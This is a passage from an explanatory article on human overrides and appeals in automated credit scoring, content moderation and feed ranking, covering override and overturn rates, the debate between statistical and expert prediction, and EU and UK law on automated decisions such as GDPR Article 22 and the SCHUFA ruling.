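# Human override and appeal in automated scoring, ranking and recommendation systems

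## What overrides and appeals are, and where they enter a scoring or ranking system

Some organisations use software to score people, posts or cases, and then act on the scores. A bank's software grants or refuses a credit card, a social media platform's software removes a post or places it lower in a feed, and a public agency's software recommends which cases officials should open first. An *override* is a decision by the organisation's own staff to depart from what the system recommended or decided. An *appeal* is a request by an affected person for someone to reconsider the organisation's decision. A *user control* is a setting or button that lets a person change what a recommender (software that picks and orders posts, videos or products for a viewer) shows them.

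Where an override or an appeal enters a system depends on the steps that lead from data to a decision. A credit card application goes through nearly all of these steps.

### A loan application, from data to outcome

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is a US agency that insures bank deposits and examines banks. Its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), written for its examiners, describes the approval process, and one chapter, *Scoring and Modeling*, covers the scores themselves. The text dates from March 2007, so it is a better guide to the order of the steps than to the models lenders now use.

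The data come from the application form (income, time in the current job, whether the applicant rents or owns) and from a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' reports on what people owe and how they pay. To build a scoring model, an analyst starts with past accounts the lender has sorted into good and bad. "Bad" usually means that the borrower is at least 90 days behind on payments or that the lender has written off the debt. According to the FDIC, a normal sample includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The analyst finds which answers were associated with good repayment and assigns points to each answer. A new applicant's score is the sum of these points.

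A score by itself only ranks people. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, run from 300 to 850 in their classic version and rank consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. Each lender still has to work out how often its own customers fall behind at a given score. A credit bureau's chart may predict one bad account in 20 at a score where a lender is seeing five in 20.

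The next step is to apply the *cutoff*, the score at which the system's action changes, for example from refusing a loan to granting it. Managers choose it by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. Some lenders set two cutoffs, automatically approving applicants above the higher one, automatically refusing those below the lower one, and having a person review the rest. Lenders can also add separate rules, such as counting a recent bankruptcy against an applicant whatever the score.

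Suppose a lender automatically approves applicants with credit scores of 700 or above, automatically refuses those below 660, and sends everyone in between to an underwriter, an employee who judges applications by hand. One applicant already has a credit card with a $10,000 limit and a $2,000 balance, so she is using 20% of her available credit. The bank that issued the card never reported the limit to the credit bureau. The FDIC warns that a scoring model may then substitute the highest balance on record for the missing limit. If her highest balance was $2,500, the model computes 80% use instead of 20%, and her score drops from, say, 705 to 672.

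At a score of 672, her file goes to the underwriter, who can ask for a card statement, see the real limit and approve her. The FDIC counts that approval as an override because she did not meet the system's own criteria. If the same mistake had lowered her score to 655, no employee would have opened the file. She would have received a refusal and had to find the error herself. The refusal notice is therefore a working part of the system, because without a usable reason, such as "you are using too much of your available credit", she could not guess that a missing limit was the cause.

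The last stage is the outcome. If the lender approves the applicant, she repays or defaults over the following months, and the lender can use the result to test and rebuild its model. If it refuses her, it doesn't find out whether she would have repaid.

### How moderation and feeds differ

A moderation classifier follows much the same steps. The data are the post's text, image or video. The score is an estimate of how likely the post is to break a rule. The platform removes the post if its score is above some cutoff, and may send less certain cases to human moderators.

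The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires a platform that restricts a user's content to give the user a *statement of reasons* explaining what it decided, on what ground, and how to challenge the decision. Platforms also file a record of each statement in a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630.27 million of these records from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. The database format has 35 fields, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), including a required free-text field for the facts behind the decision and an entry on whether the decision was automated.

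Those entries on automation are hard to trust, so nobody outside the companies can tell how often a person reviewed a post before it was removed. TikTok marked 91% of its records as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although both described extensive automated moderation in their periodic reports. X reported making nearly all of its decisions without automation and on the same day the user posted, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

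Small error rates matter at this scale. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 for its automated moderation, meaning that 96% of the items its systems flagged broke a rule. If that figure is right, 4 million of every 100 million flagged items would be mistakes. A platform cannot have staff study each item beforehand as an underwriter studies a file, so much of the correction has to come afterwards, through appeals from the people whose posts it removed. There is also no later event, like a loan default, to show whether a removal was right. The only check is for somebody to read the post and apply the rule again, and two careful readers may disagree.

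A feed ranker orders posts rather than approving or rejecting them. In a typical design, the software gathers candidate posts for one viewer, predicts how likely that viewer is to click, watch, reply to or hide each one, combines the predictions into a single score per post, and sorts by score. Raising one post lowers others. The post in 300th place is still on the platform, but few people will scroll that far. The person who posted it normally gets no notice, because there is no single decision to report. One exception is a "shadow ban", where the platform quietly limits the reach of a post or account; the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) lists it among the decisions that users may challenge.

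Like a feed, software that ranks cases for officials can determine which items people see. If an inspector has time for 40 files a week and the list holds 200, the order determines which ones the inspector reads.

### Who can step in

| Who acts | When | What they know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: underwriters, moderators, caseworkers | Usually before the decision takes effect | The file, the score, and whatever they find out by asking | The result in one case |
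| The affected person | After the decision | Their own circumstances, and the reason in the notice | Nothing directly; they can request a new decision and send evidence |
| The user of a feed | At any time | Their own tastes, and what the feed has shown them | Their own feed |
| Managers | At any time | Totals: approvals, losses, overrides, appeals | The cutoff, the rules, the model, or whether the system runs at all |

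Staff have the most direct power over a single case, at least on paper. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes their options in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) as overriding, suspending or disregarding an output. The checklist also covers whether the job description mentions overriding, whether the override button is easy to reach, and whether staff have a maximum workload. An employee who can overrule a score but has only 30 seconds per file has very little power in practice.

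Someone who appeals depends on another person to act. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* sets out three routes for appealing a platform's decision in the EU: the platform's internal complaint system, an independent dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator, and the courts. The platform must engage with the dispute settlement body in good faith but need not follow its decision. The appellant does, however, have information that the decision-maker lacks. In the loan example, only the applicant and her other bank know the true limit on her card.

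Managers work from totals and rarely see individual applicants, but only they can correct an error for everyone it affects. A lender that learned about the missing limits could ask for the figure on its application form, and thousands of people would never need an underwriter's help. When a model's predictions become less accurate, moving the cutoff is one of the most common adjustments and often the easiest, according to the FDIC. The EDPS would give some of this power to the employees who supervise a system. Its checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets them halt the whole system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a general fault. The EDPS also treats frequent intervention as a sign of a faulty system. If a system needs constant correction to avoid harm, the organisation should fix it before using it.

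### Advising and deciding

In practice, a system decides if its output takes effect even when the person does nothing, and advises if nothing happens until somebody acts. The lender above uses the same score both ways. Its software settles every case below 660 or at 700 and above, and only advises the underwriter on those in between.

The distinction weakens once staff nearly always follow the advice. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final choice between custody and a rehabilitation programme, but they often followed the tool, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If an officer accepts an output mainly because a computer produced it, the result is the same as if the computer had decided alone. The EDPS calls this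 "quasi-automation", a term it takes from Wagner (2019).

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to place each job seeker in one of three categories, which determined how much support that person would get. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had heavy caseloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, so in those offices the algorithm's recommendation was in practice the decision. This matters legally because several laws treat a decision as "solely automated" when it lacks *meaningful human involvement*, which means review by someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome.

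Staff who almost always agree with a system may have stopped thinking, or they may be carefully reviewing a system that is nearly always right. The difference shows in how they behave when the system is wrong, so the EDPS suggests planting artificial errors and periodically having staff decide without the system's help. Until an organisation has run such a test, the EDPS recommends that a system whose recommendations staff rely on heavily be treated as though it operates by itself, and supervised accordingly. This seems the right default, because a high rate of agreement alone can't show whether staff are reviewing carefully.

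People can trust a system's output too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept the output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when an AI tool gave them incorrect suggestions. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject the output even when it is more accurate than the alternative. For example, an underwriter might return to personal judgement after seeing one high-scoring borrower default, although the scorecard picks better borrowers overall. Resistance is not always aversion, and the FDIC accepts that overrides may rise for a while after a lender changes systems, until staff have reasonable confidence in the new one.

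### Override rates and overturn rates

The *override rate* is the share of the system's recommendations that staff depart from, and it means little without its denominator. The FDIC divides the number of overrides by the number of applicants. A lender with 30 overrides among 1,000 applicants therefore has a rate of 3%. But if the software settled 800 of those applications automatically and underwriters saw only 200, the same 30 overrides amount to 15% of the cases in which a person had any chance to disagree. (Lenders also compute separate rates for applicants above and below the cutoff.)

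The *overturn rate* is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer reverses. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the DSA began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. That figure covers only appealed decisions, so it is not the error rate for all moderation decisions. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, receives 50 appeals and reverses 15 removals, its overturn rate is 30%, but it has reversed only 1.5% of its removals. The share of removals that were actually wrong could be higher or lower than either figure, because some people with good cases never appeal and some reviewers get the appeal wrong.

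Comparisons between appeal routes need the same caution. In the first half of 2025, dispute settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Users who take a dispute to an outside body are a small and unusual group, so the gap between this rate and the 30% for internal appeals doesn't show that platforms wrongly reject a fifth of internal appeals.

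### Outcomes that nobody sees

Checking whether a decision was right is harder still when the decision determines whether the outcome can be observed. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the standard example from lending, where repayment or default is observable only if the lender makes the loan. Bail decisions have the same problem, because courts can observe whether a released defendant appears for trial or commits another crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

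This distorts judgements about the software as well as about people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research finding that tests on approved applicants misstate how accurate and fair credit models are for all applicants. Lenders partly compensate with "reject inference", in which they make assumptions about how refused applicants would have repaid and add those guesses to the data. Lending to some of the people the model rejects and recording whether they repay would address the problem directly, but the FDIC considers this too expensive to do merely for a better model.

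Overrides change which outcomes a lender can observe. If an underwriter refuses an applicant who scored above the cutoff, the lender never learns whether that applicant would have repaid, so it can't check whether the refusal was right. Accepting an applicant below the cutoff produces a repayment record, but the underwriter had a reason to trust that applicant, so the record may be poor evidence of how other applicants with the same score would repay.

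## Deciding whether a decision should yield to a person

Every override or appeal takes time and can turn a right decision into a wrong one, so an organisation needs a reason to allow it. Supporters of human intervention argue that a person may know something the model doesn't, that people should get a hearing on decisions that affect them, and that somebody has to be accountable for the result. Opponents reply that statistical rules usually predict at least as well as experts, and that discretion introduces inconsistency and bias.

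### What a person may know that the model doesn't

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of when a person should override a prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate. The equation has no variable for broken legs, which are too rare to matter in most of the data, but this one makes it very unlikely that he will go.

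The unreported credit limit in the loan example is a broken leg of this kind. A card statement proves that the model used a wrong figure, and anyone who reads it can tell which way the score should move. Most reasons staff have for overruling a score are weaker. An underwriter may find one applicant evasive and another impressive, but he forms impressions of nearly everyone he meets, and they may have little to do with who repays.

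Gordon Allport, another psychologist, made a more sweeping objection to statistics in the 1940s. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. On that view, an expert should set the group figure aside and study each person. But an official who must make a decision never knows all the causes of a person's behavior. If everything she knows about a young man places him in a group where 80% reoffend, she will make the fewest mistakes over many such cases by predicting that each person will reoffend. Looking more closely at each person could still improve her predictions, and researchers can test whether experts who do so predict better.

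### How experts compare with formulas

Meehl compared how often an expert and a formula correctly predicted the same outcomes. He had about 20 such studies in 1954, and the formula matched or beat the expert in nearly all of them. In a preface he wrote in 1996, excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that the many studies since 1954 had overwhelmingly come out the same way.

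The best-known comparison of formulas with experts is a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, which pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They did substantially better in just under half the studies, experts did in eight, and the rest were roughly ties. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found a 13% accuracy advantage for statistical methods in their most stringent sample. The size of the advantage varied with the type of prediction, the formula, and how much information the practitioners had.

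When an expert performs only as well as a formula, the formula still has advantages: it is normally cheaper, and it gives the same answer to the same facts every time, which a tired expert may not. People can also use discretion unequally. Studies of US courts have found judges treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

These studies do not fully settle whether to allow overrides, because most of them compare a person working alone with a formula working alone. Someone who can overrule a score sees it first and departs from it only in selected cases. An underwriter could be less accurate than the scorecard on average and still be right about the few applicants whose scores he overrules. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians with this freedom find too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right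 ones.

Staff can also contribute their observations without overruling the system. In one early comparison, a formula predicted how psychiatric patients would respond to shock therapy clearly better than hospital staff did, even though some of its inputs were the staff's own vague impressions of the patients. The staff's observations were useful, but they were poor at combining them into a prediction. Similarly, if a credit limit is recorded wrongly, a lender can have underwriters correct it and then rerun the score, leaving the weighting to the model.

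In *Violent Offenders* (1998), Quinsey, Harris, Rice and Cormier called for statistical methods to completely replace existing practice in judging how dangerous offenders are. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), Solove and Matsumi argue that people's poor judgment doesn't imply that machines will do better, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations. This objection is strongest where a decision requires more than a forecast. A formula may be the best available guide to whether a defendant will reoffend, but a judge still has to decide how high the risk must be to justify keeping him in jail.

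### Whether people have a right to be heard

So far the case for a person rests on accuracy, but lawyers often start with due process, the principle that the state must give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes something important from them. Danielle Citron applied it to software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). According to Green's summary in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), she argued that automated systems threaten due process because the people they affect often get no notice and no real chance to inspect or challenge a decision. Citron also distinguished rules from standards. Software can apply a rule with a fixed answer, such as an income limit, but a standard such as "reasonable efforts to find work" needs somebody to judge what is reasonable.

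*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process and covering private companies as well as the state. US proposals at the time relied mostly on audits and impact assessments, which examine a whole system. Kaminski and Urban want the individual right in addition to those checks. They acknowledge that challenges may reduce the savings from automation, and that reviewers who trust the machine too much may be biased against the person complaining.

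Hearings can also benefit people other than the complainant. According to Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a challenge to one decision can uncover an error that affects the whole system, which can save money in the long run. The unreported credit limit was such an error.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, puts the case against a general right. He considers decisions that officials make in large numbers, with enough past data to predict from, such as welfare, hiring and bail. He tests four possible grounds for the right:

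- people decide more accurately across the population;
- affected people have an interest in taking part and in giving and hearing reasons;
- machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual;
- machine decisions harm third parties or society at large.

He concludes that none of them supports a general right to a human decision. In most cases he would replace it with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A risk score is well calibrated in the usual sense if, for example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the bad outcome.

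Two of his examples show why the issue is hard. In 2018, under community pressure, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The human decision-makers who replaced it found far fewer. In Arkansas, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious employee looked into it.

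Flint supports Huq, since residents needed working pipes more than they needed a person to choose where to dig. Taylor's case is harder for him, because a system can be well calibrated for applicants in general while holding a false record about one of them. Better calibration would have helped the average applicant, but Taylor needed somebody to correct her file. Huq's own analysis allows for this, because he thinks claims to a human decision are really about when a person gets involved. People already choose the data and design the model. An appeal adds a person later, when the affected individual can supply a fact nobody had before.

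A right to a human decision could also gain acceptance even if the philosophical argument for it is not settled. According to Shany (2023), advocates and lawmakers have justified new human rights with moral claims, analysis of a problem and broad political support. Public support may not last, though. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may in time call for governments to use AI.

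### Whether a person in charge means somebody is accountable

When a named official signs a decision, the affected person can question that official and a court can hold them responsible. Many governments have therefore allowed algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. Green collected 41 such policies, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

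Green first objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Agencies also adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

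His second objection is that oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and shifts the blame to employees with little power. After the Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but their superiors chose to buy the system and keep using it.

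Green finds the same evasion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so Green argues that there is no reason to use one that must not change any.

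Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would first have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that its use crosses no "red line", such as police use of facial recognition, which many campaigners want banned. If staff are to work with the algorithm, the agency would also need experiments showing that they decide better with it than alone, and a plan for monitoring its use afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

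The role he would give an algorithm depends on how far people can rely on it, given the stakes, and on how much individual judgement the decision requires:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people; the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or entirely the algorithm | Mainly people; the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |

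The evidence against oversight is less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites a study of child protection screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff caught many of the algorithm's errors, and experiments in which people did better if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice. So some forms of oversight may work, and Green accepts that it is an open question how far oversight can improve. He wants an agency to prove that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

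His default of leaving difficult decisions to people alone also has a weakness, because the research since Meehl gives little reason to expect people to predict better unaided. He can answer, correctly, that such decisions involve more than prediction, but an agency would still need to check that its staff make them well.

More importantly, approval before launch can't correct a mistake about one person a year later. Green criticises after-the-fact review because it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. That is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone. But most of his evidence concerns people judging an algorithm's output, often without new facts. A reviewer who has new evidence, such as a card statement, has an easier task. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest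 AI systems, which could lighten the burden on individuals by letting affected communities challenge a system together.

Green's argument is therefore stronger against using human review to justify adopting a doubtful system than against letting people correct errors in a system whose use is already justified.

### Whether human involvement makes decisions seem fairer

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues studied how such decisions look to the people affected by them. Their case was a system that Amsterdam proposed in 2019 to help find illegal holiday rentals but never put into use. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to tourists, then had 223 people online each read one version of a scenario. In some versions, software assessed a reported property and triggered a warning letter to the owner. In others,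 the software flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated the result and decided whether to send the letter.

Participants rated the civil servant working with AI as more able and more benevolent than AI alone. Average benevolence was negative in both cases, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, on a scale from −3 to +3. Fairness ratings rose by 0.42 points for each extra point of perceived ability and by 0.63 for each point of perceived integrity, while perceived benevolence made no significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, human involvement raised perceived fairness by increasing the decision-maker's perceived ability and integrity.

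Earlier studies comparing AI alone with AI plus a person were inconclusive. In the two that found no significant difference, the person supervised the system or checked only its less certain outputs. Yurrita and colleagues think their result may differ because the civil servant in their study made the final decision. If so, adding a nominal supervisor may not make a system seem fairer.

The participants judged an imaginary case in which a person was involved from the start, so the study doesn't show how someone feels after losing an appeal. It also doesn't show that the civil servant would decide better. Together with Green, it suggests a risk that a visible human decision-maker could make a bad system more acceptable to the people it harms. An organisation should test separately whether intervention seems fair and whether it improves decisions.

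### A break-even rule

Whether overrides improve decisions depends on how often they are right and on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a correct override gains *G* compared with leaving the system's decision alone, and a wrong one loses *L*. If a share *p* of overrides are correct, the average result per override is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

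In a low-side override, an underwriter accepts an applicant whose score fails the cutoff. If the lender earns $300 when such an applicant repays and loses $2,700 when she defaults, it breaks even when 90% of them repay (2,700/3,000). An underwriter who is right about eight in ten loses the lender money, though he may sound skilled, because ten loans earn $2,400 and lose $5,400.

In a high-side override, he refuses an applicant whose score passes, so the gain and loss are reversed. A correct refusal saves $2,700 and a wrong one gives up $300, so he needs to be right only 10% of the time. On these figures, extra refusals are much easier to justify than extra approvals, although selective labels make them harder to check.

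A platform might consider it equally bad to leave a harmless post down and to restore a harmful one. Then *G* equals *L*, and restoring posts is worthwhile if more than 50% of the restorations are correct. For posts that could get somebody hurt, *L* is larger, so a higher percentage must be correct.

By the same formula and figures, the lender should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. An applicant at 89% needs only weak new evidence in her favor to cross that cutoff. For an applicant at 70%, the odds of repaying are 7 to 3 and the lender needs 9 to 1, so the new fact must be almost four times as common among similar applicants who repay as among those who default. Proof that the model had the wrong income might meet that test, but a good impression in an interview probably wouldn't.

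Review costs money even when the reviewer changes nothing. If each review costs *c*, and staff override a share *r* of the cases they review, then every override has to cover *c*/*r* in review costs. The condition becomes

*p* > (*L* + *c*/*r*) / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a loan review costs $15 and underwriters approve one in ten of the rejected applicants they look at. Each approval then has to cover $150 in review costs, and the break-even share rises from 90% to 95%. If they approve only one in 20, it reaches 100%, so the lender could not profit from the reviews even if the underwriters' judgement were perfect.

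Suppose, for illustration, that correctly restoring a removed post gains $10, wrongly restoring one loses $10, and each review costs 50 cents. If staff check removals at random and restore one in ten, 75% of those restorations must be correct for review to break even. If they review only appealed removals and restore 30%, about the rate the European Commission reports for platforms' internal appeals, the break-even share falls to 58%. Appeals can lower the cost of review per restoration because staff look at cases where somebody claims to know of a mistake.

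The answer depends on whose gains and losses go into the formula. If the loan also saves the applicant $600 compared with a more expensive lender, counting her benefit raises *G* to $900 and lowers the threshold to 75%. A default can hurt her as well, and counting that harm would raise the threshold again. The formula also leaves out any value in the hearing itself, so someone who accepts Citron's argument may want an appeal route even where it loses money.

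### Questions for a designer

A designer can start by asking how much harm each kind of mistake would do and who would bear it. If the organisation keeps the savings while applicants bear the harm from errors, its break-even figure will understate the need for review.

The need for human review also depends on whether the decision can be undone, and how quickly. A platform can restore a removed post within minutes, but a post about today's news may lose most of its readers if it stays down until tomorrow. A night in jail or a lost home is much harder to make up for. Where harm comes quickly and is hard to reverse, a person should review the case before the decision takes effect. In other cases, a prompt appeal may be enough.

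The choice also depends on who holds information that the model lacks. Staff who see only the model's inputs have little to add, but staff who can telephone an applicant or ask for a document may find an unusual fact that makes the model's prediction unreliable. If only the affected person knows the missing fact, an appeal with a clear statement of the reasons for the decision will help more than a staff override. If the same fact keeps turning up, it should be added to the model.

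The volume of decisions limits what human review can achieve. Spending one minute on each of the 3.4 million moderation decisions that the eight large platforms recorded daily would take about 7,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and a minute is little time to consider a disputed post. At that scale, a designer has to choose which cases people see, based on whether someone appeals, how much is at stake or how uncertain the system is.

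Finally, whether a decision should yield to a person depends partly on whose interests the score or ranking serves. Flint's pipe-finding tool was built to do what residents wanted, so its accuracy was a strong reason not to override it. A credit score measures the lender's risk, so an applicant can reasonably want a say even when the score is accurate. A feed is supposed to serve the viewer, and she may want to see something other than what the ranker accurately predicts she will click on, so she needs no special evidence to overrule it.

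## Finding out what the law requires

The EU, the UK and some US states each have their own rules on when a person must be able to override an automated decision, and a lender or platform may fall under more than one of them. Most cases can be resolved by asking whether the law covers the decision, whether a person's involvement exempts it, and what the organisation must then do for the person affected.

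### Whether the law covers the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The rule therefore applies only if there is a decision, the decision is significant, and no person plays a real part in it. The UK's version of the GDPR has the same three conditions.

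The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains what counts as a decision in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, its draft guidance on automated decision-making dated 31 March 2026. Under the guidance, a decision involves some evaluation of personal information. If a business has chosen not to take certain payment cards, its software makes no new decision when it rejects one, because a person settled the matter in advance. But a lettings platform does make a decision when its software weighs someone's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks a lease.

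The lender in the earlier example automatically refuses anyone who scores below 660. This cutoff isn't comparable to the payment card rule, even though the lender's managers chose the number in advance, because the software still has to evaluate each applicant's data to find out who falls below it. A rule against lending to anyone under 18 would be much closer to the payment card rule.

Decisions with legal effects include refusing a visa or a benefit, setting a tax bill and issuing a fine. The ICO counts the automatic refusal of an online credit application as similarly significant. A video service's recommendations usually aren't, because they influence only what someone watches next. But the ICO thinks that a children's game probably does cross the line if it profiles players and offers them personalised rewards to keep them playing. A feed could therefore fall under the rule if it manipulates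 vulnerable users, though most feeds will not. (The Digital Services Act has separate rules for removed posts, in Articles 17, 20 and 21, and for recommenders, in Articles 27 and 38.)

The same decision can be trivial for one person and serious for another. The ICO wants organisations to apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell who will be seriously affected.

It is harder to tell whether the law applies when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. A German bank refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and the banks made the decisions.

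In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain a score it hadn't calculated, while SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated, would owe the applicant nothing. Under the ruling, SCHUFA doesn't escape its obligations because a bank employee signed the refusal.

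The ruling leaves open how much reliance is "strong". A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low bureau score clearly relies strongly on it, but one that treats the score as a minor input among ten might not. A bureau's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use its scores, so it needs to ask them. The 2025 Austrian ruling on KSV1870 also concerned a credit bureau. Companies that sell hiring or fraud scores could face the same argument, although the Court considered only credit.

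### When a person's involvement is meaningful

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human review at the end of the process. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK has since put this idea into legislation, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

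The ICO turns that phrase into a working test. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to do this for every decision. If a lender refuses 10,000 applicants and an underwriter carefully checks 500 of them, the other 9,500 refusals are still solely automated. The ICO also expects the organisation to keep a record of what the reviewer did.

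The person needs authority over the decision and must also step in before the organisation applies it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. That decision is solely automated, so an appeal route, however good, doesn't take a decision outside the rule. Having people design the system or enter the data doesn't either.

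When a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, a warning passes the test of meaningful human involvement if a human resources manager reviews the data before choosing to issue it. The manager can find out whether the clock was wrong or the trains weren't running. If the manager signed every warning the system proposed, it would be hard to call that involvement meaningful, even though the manager would have the same job title and authority.

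Drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud went to court in the Netherlands to find out how its systems had reached that conclusion. Uber replied that its employees had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic. Showing that someone is assigned to review decisions is therefore not enough, and the organisation needs evidence of what its reviewers do.

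In the loan example, the rule covers the applicant if she scores 655, because the software refuses her automatically. If she scores 672, the underwriter reviews her application, so the rule doesn't cover her, though it probably would if he always followed the score. The Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade overrides would also fail the ICO's test.

The test is whether a person could change the decision and properly considered doing so, not whether they improved it. Green's evidence that people often follow bad advice and reject good advice is therefore a problem for this part of the law, because an organisation could satisfy every criterion with well-trained reviewers who lower the system's accuracy.

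Reviewing every refusal also takes a lot of staff time. If a lender refuses 10,000 people a year, a ten-minute review of each refusal takes about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time job. If the software decides instead and 3% of those people contest the result, half an hour on each case takes 150 hours. Many organisations will prefer to accept that the rule covers them and provide the safeguards. This may work better for an applicant with a card statement to show than a hurried review she never hears about, provided the refusal notice tells her what to challenge.

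### What an organisation owes for an automated decision

Despite its wording as a right, Article 22 works as a ban with exceptions. The Court of Justice confirmed in the SCHUFA case that the ban applies even if the affected person never invokes it. An organisation may make a covered decision only if one of these conditions holds:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
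- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Each exception has limits. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, which is doubtful if an applicant has no other way to get the loan. A German provision on credit scoring might have authorised SCHUFA's scores, but the Court of Justice seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR and left the German court to decide. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

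An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It normally has one month to tell the person what it has done about such a request.

People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. She asked the credit bureau for an explanation, and the dispute over what it had to tell her reached the Court.

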